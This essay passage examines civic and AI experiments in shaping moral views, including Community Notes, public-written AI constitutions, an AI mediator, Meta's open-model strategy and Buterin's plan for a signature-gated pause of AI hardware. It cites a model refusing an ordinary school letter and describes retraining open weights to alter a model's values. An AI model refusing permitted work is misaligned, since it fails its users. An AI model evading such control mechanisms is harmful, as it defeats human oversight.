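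Less encouragingly, notes in the same surveys made people less likely to agree with a post's specific claim but had no significant effect on whether they called the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many people accepted the correction and still thought the post expressed a larger truth. If so, the notes corrected people's factual beliefs without changing their broader outlook, which is where most moral disagreement lies.

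Outside researchers have since confirmed part of the effect on sharing. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note reduced the further growth in reposts by about 55 percent for right-leaning posts and 42 percent for left-leaning ones. It also found signs that a late note may draw attention to a stale post. However, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one research team estimated a 61 percent reduction in the spread of misleading posts, then found no effect on engagement in a later analysis. Both results could be true if a visible note slows the post it is attached to, but too few misleading posts get one in time to affect total engagement.

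That seems likely, because most notes never appear. Fewer than half of the 15,368 notes written in the pilot's first 45 weeks had enough ratings for the model to score. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90 percent never reached the public. It also found that the average delay before publication had fallen from over 100 days in 2022 to about two weeks, which is still long after most posts have stopped spreading. Some of the unpublished notes were poor or unnecessary, but others were accurate notes on divisive subjects, which a bridging rule is most likely to hold back.

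Despite these problems, Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system, and it began testing with X's open-source algorithm. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) explains that neither Meta nor X automatically reduces the reach of a post that receives a note. In July 2025 X also began to let AI programs write notes, though people still had to rate them before they could appear. AI programs can produce more notes and produce them faster, but the shortage of human ratings remains. An AI writer that learns from those ratings will learn to avoid saying anything one side dislikes.

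Notes do not seem to reform the people they correct. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that people whose posts received notes kept their followers' loyalty. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (August 2026) reported no significant overall change in what people posted after a correction. The quarter of accounts that had been the most misleading beforehand then wrote about 10 percent more original posts and 8 percent more misleading ones, mostly on non-political subjects.

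None of these studies measured moral views. Community Notes could still affect a moral contest by correcting factual claims that people use in their arguments. Defenders of slavery often claimed that enslaved people in the West Indies lived better than English laborers. A note giving the death rates on sugar plantations would have helped the abolitionists, but it would have appeared only if enough of the planters' sympathizers had rated it helpful.

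### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write the principles for a language model. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution, and training then favors the answers that fit the principles better. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they turned public opinion into such a list:

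1. They recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region, and who had all heard of generative AI.
2. These people voted on short statements in a version of Polis and added their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275.
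4. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by the usual Polis score, the product of their support in each group.
5. They kept the highest-ranking statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They merged similar ones and reworded the result as 75 instructions, most of which begin "Choose the response that".

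The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups therefore needed about 85 percent in each, and one with 95 percent in one group needed 76 percent in the other. The median statement scored 0.70 and just missed. This rule was much stricter than majority rule, since a proposal supported by everyone in one group and 70 percent of the other would have failed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. The cutoff itself had no democratic basis, since the researchers set it by the length of a document that a company had written.

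Some statements failed because hardly anyone liked them, such as the proposal that AI should be an ordained minister. Others failed because the two groups disagreed about them. These included statements that AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers had started the process with 21 statements of their own as examples of good statements. Some of these proposed that AI should prioritize marginalized communities, correct historical injustices and support democracy, but none of the 75 principles makes these demands.

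The public's list shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity, balanced information and access for people with disabilities. But some of its principles would hinder an unpopular moral claim. One is to choose the answer that "least promotes extreme beliefs", and another is to choose the most law-abiding answer. Either would have counted against abolitionists in 1750. The list does include a principle against endorsing slavery, but the researchers had taken that idea from Anthropic's constitution and put it among their 21 starting statements.

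Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was more likely to answer that the moon landings happened and that dogfighting should be illegal, where the other model declined to answer. It refused political questions more often, so its answers resembled those of every political group slightly less. A model that refuses political questions may be good for moral contest because it leaves people free to argue with each other, but it is less useful to a small group that needs help with its argument.

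The researchers could not measure directly whether either model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow particular principles. The project had little practical effect on Anthropic's products. The company later said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

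The exercise expanded the group writing principles from a few employees to about a thousand members of the public, then discarded whatever they seriously disagreed about. Participants could not discuss the statements, and nobody measured their opinions before and after, so the project provides no evidence of moral change. Huang and colleagues interpret the high agreement as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But most people already agree that AI should be truthful and kind. The disputes begin when the two conflict, and the constitution left those trade-offs to the model.

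### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political decisions gain legitimacy from free discussion among equals. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested it in experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, on subjects such as immigration, the minimum wage and childcare, and reported the results in *Science* in 2024.

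Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and the mediator's language model drafts several statements that might express the group's view. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick one. The members then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the mediator drafts and ranks revised statements the same way.

The voting rule compares the drafts in pairs. If four of five members prefer a statement recommending milder treatment of slaves to one recommending abolition, the first statement wins, however strongly the fifth member objects. Polis can give a small group a veto, but she has none here, so her influence depends on what the language model writes into the drafts.

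The evidence on how these statements treat minority opinions is fairly encouraging. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the early statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the statements written after the criticisms gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. This is probably because dissenters had more to criticize, which gave the model more of their views to include. However, a statement can describe a minority's objection fairly and still recommend what the majority wanted.

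Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, as *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) notes. The mediators were other participants, whom the researchers paid for statements that the group liked, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional mediator. The researchers thought the important advantage of AI mediation was that it could be fast and fair for large numbers of people.

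Groups were less divided after the process than before it. The same team then repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the British public and found that separate groups moved in the same direction on some questions. This is the best evidence from any of these trials that a system changed people's opinions as well as identifying them. It is less clear why those opinions changed. The separate groups may have moved together because they responded to the same good arguments, but they also shared a mediator, and any slant in its drafts would have reached them all. Other experiments have shown that AI can persuade people very effectively when used for that purpose. The fall in division also doesn't show whether the majority took up a minority's point or the minority gave in.

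The experiments did not test for moral progress, and it's hard to see how they could have. The researchers would have needed some standard other than agreement to judge whether a change was an improvement.

Critics have also objected to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine that optimizes for it may work against the free exchange he valued. The paper also summarizes Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that such technical solutions take the politics out of political questions, which is close to Mouffe's complaint. A defender could reply that nobody has to adopt the statement, and that people can go on disagreeing after seeing a fair account of their disagreement. That reply is reasonable for an experiment, but weaker when a government commissions the statement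 in order to act on it.

The system has other practical limits. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it does not inform participants and only seeks common ground among people who already know the subject. Britons who knew nothing about the Middle Passage would have learned about it only if another participant brought it up. *Habermolt* (2026) adds that AI makes the mediator faster but saves participants no work, since they still have to read, write and come back. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. A representative could speak for someone who would be in danger speaking for herself, but people whose representatives listen for them will not hear the other side, and so have less reason to change their minds.

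### Taiwan's law on scam advertisements

Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent advertising met in March 2024. According to Tang, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random telephone numbers and chose about 450 of the volunteers to reflect the population. They met online in groups of about ten, and AI helped run and summarize the discussions. Their proposals included making platforms pay for losses from scams and slowing traffic to companies that ignored the rules. More than 85 percent of participants supported the package.

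Tang says the government proposed a draft law in May and the legislature passed it in July. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July 2024 (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024). In September the ministry designated four foreign advertising platforms under the Act and told them to name legal representatives in Taiwan by the end of October (Global Compliance News, *Taiwan new anti-fraud regulations for online advertising platforms*, 2024). In Tang's example, if someone loses a million dollars to a scam advertisement that Facebook knew about and failed to remove, Facebook must cover the loss.

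Tang also says that advertisements impersonating well-known people fell by more than 94 percent within a year. This figure comes from a former minister and covers only one kind of scam, and criminals may have switched to others. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) later reported that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and July 2026, or nearly 400,000 a month. The number of removals depends on how many scam advertisements criminals post as well as how many the platform catches, so it neither confirms nor refutes Tang's figure. The legislature evidently still considered fraud a serious problem, since it raised the penalties in December 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025).

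The assembly had a much clearer effect on the law than vTaiwan's discussion of Uber did. A minister who wanted a law had convened it, and the companies that lost out were foreign. The assembly also shows that ordinary people can recommend strong measures against powerful businesses, and that random selection can bring in people who would never join an online debate. But the moral question was already settled, so the participants mainly had to work out who should pay for fraud, and they may well have changed their minds about that. The published claims of success concern advertisements and laws, not changes in moral views.

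### Engaged California

California launched a program called Engaged California in February 2025, with Tang among its public supporters. The state had planned to begin with another subject but switched to recovery from the fires that had destroyed parts of Los Angeles in January. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, officials invited more than 3,000 affected residents, who left over 2,500 comments between March and August. The comments led to 19 proposed actions, and participants then voted for five priorities, including burying power lines, improving the water supply for firefighters and speeding up building permits.

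People chose whether to take part, so the results may not represent all the survivors. They cast 3,977 votes on the 19 proposals, which is about what 210 people could have cast by voting on every one. The state reports that agencies have already begun to act in each area, but a government would probably have taken many of the listed actions anyway, such as federal loans and faster permits. People from different fire zones had very similar priorities, which is useful for planning but not surprising, since they had just lived through the same disaster.

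For the next round, the state asked its own employees how to make government more efficient. More than 1,400 responded over ten weeks, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. They knew a great deal about the subject, but an employee who thinks her department treats people unjustly may hesitate to say so on a platform her employer runs.

The first round open to every Californian dealt with AI and work. An online questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July 2026, followed by live forums with a smaller group. The California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) that this group would reflect the state's workforce and that the goal was to find areas of agreement. The California Office of Data and Innovation reported that an executive order of 21 May directed state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable".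 That is more than vTaiwan's participants got, but an agency can still reject an unwelcome finding by calling it impractical.

Governor Gavin Newsom announced the resulting report on 13 October 2026. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The questionnaire had asked mainly about jobs, so participants apparently widened the agenda. But the themes are so general that people who would disagree about any specific rule could support all of them. For example, someone who wants to ban AI from schools and someone who wants it in every classroom can both ask for rules on safe use.

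Neither the announcement nor the state's account of the wildfire round reports any change of opinion. California could check for one fairly cheaply by asking people in the live forums the same questions before and after they met, and by asking a similar group that did not meet. The version of the bill AB 2103 described in a California Legislature analysis would keep outside funders from choosing the topics. It would also require the state to report who took part, what they recommended and what happened afterward, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

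## Companies' case for open models, 2023 to 2026

The thousand Americans who voted on principles for Anthropic's experimental model could not download the model and change it. Open weights would have let them do so, whatever the company decided later. Groups that disagreed could each have kept their own version instead of settling on one set of values. Since 2023, several companies, above all Meta, have defended open release as a matter of principle. They also have business reasons for it, and Meta's record is more consistent with those reasons than with the principle.

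### Assistants as newspapers

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, expects AI assistants to come between people and almost everything they read or watch. In a talk quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees*, he warned against letting a few assistants control every citizen's "digital diet". He thinks no assistant can be free of bias, just as no newspaper is. Democracies rely on having many newspapers with different biases, and LeCun wants many assistants for the same reason.

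Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* reproduces a talk describing a plan called Project Tapestry. Contributors would first build one open platform that covers every language and value system at a basic level. Governments, businesses, universities and charities could then tune it for the people they serve. According to TechCentral.ie, LeCun is one of the main people behind the plan.

William Lloyd Garrison started his abolitionist newspaper, *The Liberator*, in Boston in 1831 with very little money, and most of its early subscribers were Black. Open weights could let people with similarly little money build an assistant that argues for a dissenting moral view, because someone else has already paid for the most expensive part of the training. But Garrison could write independently of the editors who defended slavery, whereas a hundred assistants tuned from one model share a starting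 point and may all miss whatever its builders missed.

LeCun has also compared language models to the printing press. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he argued in 2026 that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisted printing, which nonetheless brought mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. Printers also produced many editions of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for hunting witches. Cheap printing helped people spread moral errors as well as corrections, and the witch trials went on for more than two centuries after the press arrived.

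### Principle and business

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, alongside the Llama 3.1 model. He predicted that open models would overtake closed ones much as Linux, a free operating system, had overtaken commercial versions of Unix. He also wrote that open models would bring the benefits of AI to more people, keep a few companies from holding all the power, and be safer because outsiders could examine them.

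Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* described this as Zuckerberg's main motive for his push for open models. He did not want to depend on a rival again. If many developers used Llama, they would also improve it and build tools that Meta could use. He thought Meta would lose little by giving a model away, because competitors would soon match it and Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not make its money by selling access to models.

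A company that only wants independence from its rivals can train a good model and keep it private. If people have a right to choose the values their AI serves, they need the model's weights, or at least a supplier that lets them choose, whether or not Meta benefits. So the best evidence that a company believes in this right is what it does when openness is against its interests.

Zuckerberg stated the moral claim much more fully two years later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He writes that an agent should share its user's goals and values instead of the company's, within legal and safety limits. As a counterexample, he describes a leading model that refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. He argues that democracy and economics have shown there is no single objective answer to what the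 best life is, so people should decide what matters in their own lives.

The argument for letting each person decide is a good one about a person's own life, but it does not settle most of the great moral disputes, which have been about what some people may do to others. A slaveholding planter who decided what mattered in his own life, for example, was also deciding for several hundred other people.

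Other companies have mixed principle and business to different degrees. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The company released its first model that September, calling open development the surest way to fight censorship and bias and presenting itself as an alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly. In February 2024 it launched its first flagship model, Mistral Large, without releasing the weights.

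Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, defended openness in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, saying that a lead protected by secrecy would be temporary and that publishing work attracts talented people and earns respect. He could hardly have promised users a free choice of values, because Chinese rules of 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, either did not answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the official position.

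A month after R1 appeared, the American search company Perplexity retrained it to answer such questions and published the result as R1 1776, which R1's license allowed. This is probably the clearest demonstration that open weights let outsiders change a model's political values, although DeepSeek had never argued that they should. Someone could use the same freedom to retrain a model so that it no longer condemns slavery.

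### Meta closes and reopens

According to French Tech Journal, Meta's leaders debated every week whether to open Llama 2, and LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued hard for release before Zuckerberg agreed in 2023. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, still objected that Meta restricted how people could use the model. The license for Llama 3.2, a later version, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Few companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta.

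Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025, and Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes Meta's change of strategy to that reception. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published that July, Zuckerberg still wanted to give everyone AI to help them pursue their own goals. But he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety problems. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to release less.

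Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 but did not release its weights. People could try it on Meta's website if they logged in with a Facebook or Instagram account (Willison, *Meta's new model is Muse Spark*, 2026). Outside developers could use it only through a private preview for selected partners, which according to Fortune (2026) made it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold. Zuckerberg promised, however, that the Muse family would include open models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

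Zuckerberg kept the promise in August with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that runs on a computer with a single graphics card. Baseten, which hosts models, lists it under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows people to sell, modify and redistribute it. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg asked the United States to lower its barriers to open models. He complained that American laboratories face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and he defended distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He opposed banning foreign open models, even though they compete with his own.

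In October, Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, it fills 816 of their 1,024 gigabytes. Few households own such machines, but a church, a union or a small newspaper could buy them.

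The license is more restrictive than Glimmer's. According to Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", users must accept Meta's acceptable use rules, and the terms extend to the model's outputs. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model, though Lambert gives the limit as $20 million a month. DeepSeek's licenses have no such limit. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, but a group that Meta has some reason to dislike can't rely on that leniency.

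Days earlier, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is a safety-trained version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already replaced with 1.3. In November, Meta added Muse Ember, a small model for repetitive tasks, for which it charges $0.10 per million input tokens, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model*. Selling access to models is now part of Meta's business, which weakens one of the reasons Zuckerberg gave for openness in 2024.

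The simplest explanation for all this is that a company gives away models it could not easily sell. A company that has fallen behind needs users and developers, and can attract them by releasing open models. Once it catches up, its best model is worth more if kept private. Meta could answer that it holds back stronger models because they are more dangerous, as Zuckerberg suggested in 2025, and either motive would lead to much the same releases. In both cases, open models will usually be somewhat worse than the best ones, and their users will not decide how much worse.

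Meta's change of course did less harm to openness than it might have. Nobody can recall published weights, so people who had Llama kept it. Chinese companies also kept releasing better models while Meta did not. Lambert writes that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, more than twenty open Chinese models would have been better than any Western one. As long as several companies have different strategies, one can stop releasing open models while others continue. The danger is that something affects them all at once, such as new laws in both the United States and China or the discovery that openness no longer pays. LeCun's Tapestry would be less exposed to that danger than Meta's releases, if its contributors can find the money and agree on what to build.

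### What open weights democratize

In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguish four things companies meant by "democratizing AI." Open weights advance some of them much more than others.

- Wider use means that more people can benefit from AI. Open weights help here, but so does a free website. They matter most to people whom a hosted service would refuse, report or charge too much.
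- Wider development means that more people can help design and adapt AI. Open weights clearly deliver this, as Perplexity's version of R1 shows, although few people have the skills to retrain a large model.
- Wider profit means that more people share in the money AI makes. Open weights save money for the businesses that use them and create work for companies that host them. They do nothing for someone who loses a job to AI, and Muse Spark Open's license is meant to send some of the hosts' revenue back to Meta.
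- Wider governance means that more people have a say in decisions about AI. Open weights deliver very little of this. Zuckerberg could close Meta's models in 2025 and reopen some in 2026 without asking anyone who used them.

Zuckerberg concedes part of the last point. In Meta's August essay, he says that he should not be the sole judge of how the company deploys superintelligence, and he gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. But shareholders elect those directors, and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* makes the more general objection that access is not power, because a personal agent from one of the world's largest platforms still belongs to the platform. The platform also serves advertisers. PPC Land counts 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", the business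 that brought in $59.36 billion in a quarter and pays for Meta's computers.

Seger and colleagues also point out that these goals can conflict. An open release lets more people develop AI, but it takes a decision away from everyone else, because no parliament or citizens' assembly can reverse the release. This permanence helps a moral minority, since a majority that turns against it cannot take its AI away, but it is also the main objection of people who fear that someone will use the model to make a weapon.

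### A lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg argues that distributing AI widely is safe because rivals would check each other. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, she would win in court even when she was wrong. If everybody had one, he expects justice would be fairer than it is now, when some people can afford much better lawyers than others. He applies the same reasoning to computer security, where everyone's AI would find and repair weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives his argument some support. According to Business Standard, the company had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

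The courtroom example works only if the courts will hear the case. Dred Scott, an enslaved man in Missouri, had capable lawyers when he sued for his freedom. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens and therefore had no right to sue in federal court. A superintelligent lawyer would have faced the same judges. Such a lawyer might have helped abolitionists more by drafting speeches and organizing voters, but the abolitionists would have been competing with slaveholders who had equally good help and much more money.

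Zuckerberg does not expect power to be equal either. In 2024 he wrote that wide deployment would let larger actors check smaller bad ones. In 2026 he added that those who defend society will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. This is a reasonable answer to people who worry about terrorists, but a bad one for a moral minority that breaks an unjust law. The Jamaican authorities of 1831 saw the rebels as criminals, and under this arrangement they would have had the same AI as the rebels and far more of it. Zuckerberg's safety argument therefore conflicts with keeping moral contest open, because it relies on the state staying well ahead of everyone else, which would make dissenters easier to crush.

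Meta's plan for sharing out computing power creates a similar problem. Everyone would get a free version of its AI, and people who wanted more would bid for it in an auction. Zuckerberg says this would direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but an auction measures value by willingness to pay. By that standard, the planters' lobby would have been more valuable than the Quakers'. Quadratic funding was designed partly to avoid this problem.

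Some critics reject the choice Zuckerberg offers between control of AI by a few and distribution by companies like his. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly lists alternatives, including independent audits, liability for harm and public money for research. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" and that governments should arrange a pause. Publicly funded research seems the most relevant to moral contest, since it could continue to supply open models when no company has a reason to release them. It would also give a government more influence over the models.

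### Who owns the rest

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Nature* (2024) that even the most open AI systems do little to change who holds power. They grant that open models are easier to inspect, reuse and extend. But an AI system needs more than weights. Training a large model takes chips that mostly come from Nvidia, data that companies rarely disclose, and a great deal of poorly paid labor to label and clean that data. Meta and Google created the main programming tools, so outside developers who use them learn to build things that fit those companies' systems. Finished products reach the public mostly through clouds, phones and apps that the same few companies own. Widder, Whittaker and West add that companies have used talk of openness to argue for lighter regulation.

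In 1835, American abolitionists could print very cheaply but had trouble distributing what they printed. They mailed large numbers of pamphlets to the South, where a mob in Charleston took them from the post office and burned them. The postmaster general declined to make local postmasters deliver such material. Hundreds of independent presses did not help, because there was only one post office. An abolitionist group with its own AI model today might depend on app stores and social networks in the same way.

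The usual reply is that AI becomes cheaper so quickly that no company can hoard it for long. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the field, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that continues, a small group can have almost everything a rich company has within a few months. This reply is strong for using AI but weaker for training it, since someone still has to pay to train each new open model.

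Whether four months is a short time depends on how fast AI improves. A leader four months ahead is twice as capable as the follower if abilities double every four months, and sixteen times as capable if they come to double every month. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg raises a similar worry that an AI improving itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so end up with more power than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of that capacity to ordinary people's goals.

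This comes close to conceding the argument of Widder and his co-authors. The balance of power would depend on a few companies with enormous data centers developing self-improving AI at about the same time, and being willing to use most of their computing capacity to serve other people. Open weights would not help much if the companies stopped doing so, because publishing a model does not give others the data centers to run it.

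The lag may also depend on whether leading companies sell the public access to their best models. Developers of open models can catch up partly by distilling closed ones, which means training on the closed models' answers. If a company kept its best model for internal use, the lag could grow well beyond four months before outsiders knew about it.

### Many users and similar answers

LeCun and Zuckerberg both assume that AI in many hands will express many views. Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested something close to this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer and compared different models' responses. For example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. Across the wider test, answers from different models were on average 71 to 82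 percent similar in meaning, even when the models came from different companies.

The study could not establish why. Companies train on much the same text, and some of that text now comes from other companies' models. If that is part of the cause, distillation helps open models keep up with closed ones partly by making them more like the closed ones, a drawback Zuckerberg does not mention. A large number of models would then provide less variety than one might expect.

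For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, but the essays written with GPT-3 were not significantly more alike. The similarity came from the text that InstructGPT supplied, and the sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as in the essays written alone.

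Neither experiment measured moral views, and a metaphor about time is weak evidence of what a model would write about slavery. A committed abolitionist who asked for help with an essay against slavery would probably get it. The effect should be greater on people who have no settled view and accept whatever the assistant suggests first. If most assistants suggest the same thing, a prevailing opinion could become harder to change, even if nobody silenced its critics.

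The second experiment also gives some support to open weights. Tuning seems to have caused much of the sameness, and people who have the weights can tune a model differently. But most users don't change the products they use, so the variety that open weights make possible may exist mainly among the few people who already disagree with everyone else. That could be enough for moral contest, since those people are often the ones who start it.

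### A marketplace of ideas

This case rests on an old theory of moral change. In 1919 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is whether a thought can win acceptance in the competition of the market. In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg extends the idea from speech to action, and expects good results because rivals of every kind "naturally check and balance each other". But markets supply what people will pay for, which in the eighteenth century included sugar produced by enslaved people. Zuckerberg doesn't explain how competition between interests would improve morals as well as products.

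Holmes wrote about the market in ideas in a dissent. The defendants had thrown leaflets from a building in New York to protest against sending American troops to Russia, and the majority upheld prison sentences of up to twenty years. A market in ideas needs courts and laws that protect people who express unpopular ones, and open weights replace only a little of that protection. If a dissenter runs a model on her own computer, no company can see her questions or switch the model off, but she can still be sent to prison for what she says.

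This theory explains less about what makes others take up a new moral claim than about the other three questions from the British history of abolition. An agent that shares its user's values has no particular reason to show him someone else's. It would have helped John Newton plan his voyages, and it might have filtered out the Quakers' pamphlets because they annoyed him. Newspapers at least printed unwelcome news on the same page as the shipping prices. Zuckerberg does explain what stops a winner from ending the contest, but his answer depends on several very large companies staying roughly equal and continuing to give most of their computing power to everyone else.

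## Objections to defensive acceleration and Buterin's answers in 2025

Vitalik Buterin wants a balance of power that, unlike Zuckerberg's, doesn't rely on the generosity of large companies. In 2025 he published two essays relevant to achieving it. *d/acc: one year later* (January) partly addresses the objection that AI is arriving too fast for his program to work. *Balance of power* (December) discusses why strong organizations keep getting stronger. Other writers have raised problems that neither essay solves.

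### Too little time

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They granted that d/acc might succeed if strong AI were fifty years away. But they thought artificial general intelligence might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years later, too soon to refit the world's ventilation or repair its insecure software. Somebody would also have to slow down the dangerous technology, which means passing laws that powerful people will resent. Buterin admitted that his 2023 essay offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

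Buterin is still wary of regulation, partly because lawmakers tend to write rules for current technology. A 2024 California bill, SB-1047, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but by the end of that year DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

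Buterin prefers liability rules, which make people pay for the damage they cause with AI. He would put much of the liability on users, since they decide what the AI does. Users who might have to pay for damage an AI does on its own would prefer a system that does only what they ask. Buterin hopes this would push developers toward "mecha suits for the human mind" and away from AI that acts on its own. Since many users could never pay for a catastrophe, he would also accept liability for companies that develop models or offer them as a service. He also suggests holding owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to do catastrophic harm. A hospital or biology laboratory would then have a strong reason to secure its machines, even if it never used AI itself.

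Liability can't be enforced after human extinction, because no one would be left to sue. A company with 10 billion dollars in assets also loses no more from an accident that does a trillion dollars of damage than from one that does 10 billion. So liability should make companies careful about moderately large accidents, but it helps with the worst ones only if the same precautions prevent both.

User liability could also hurt a moral minority, because courts award damages for whatever the law counts as harm. In 1842, John Van Zandt, an Ohio farmer, carried people fleeing slavery in Kentucky in his wagon. The man who claimed to own them sued for his losses, and in 1847 the Supreme Court ruled against Van Zandt. Under user liability, an abolitionist who used an AI to plan escape routes would have owed money for every person who got away.

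### A pause switch

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of treating AI as a wartime emergency could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

In the version Buterin describes in most detail, manufacturers would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer hardware. The industrial hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not shut down one country's data centers without shutting down all the others.

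Any one of the three bodies could start a pause by refusing to sign. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of recognizing a real emergency in time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. If two signatures were enough to keep the machines running, two bodies would have to refuse, and the chance of a pause would fall to 50 percent. But requiring all three signatures also makes needless pauses more likely. If each body has a 2 percent chance per year of failing to sign for a bad reason, such as blackmail or a lost key, the chance of a needless pause is about 6 percent a year. If two signatures were enough, it would be about 0.1 percent.

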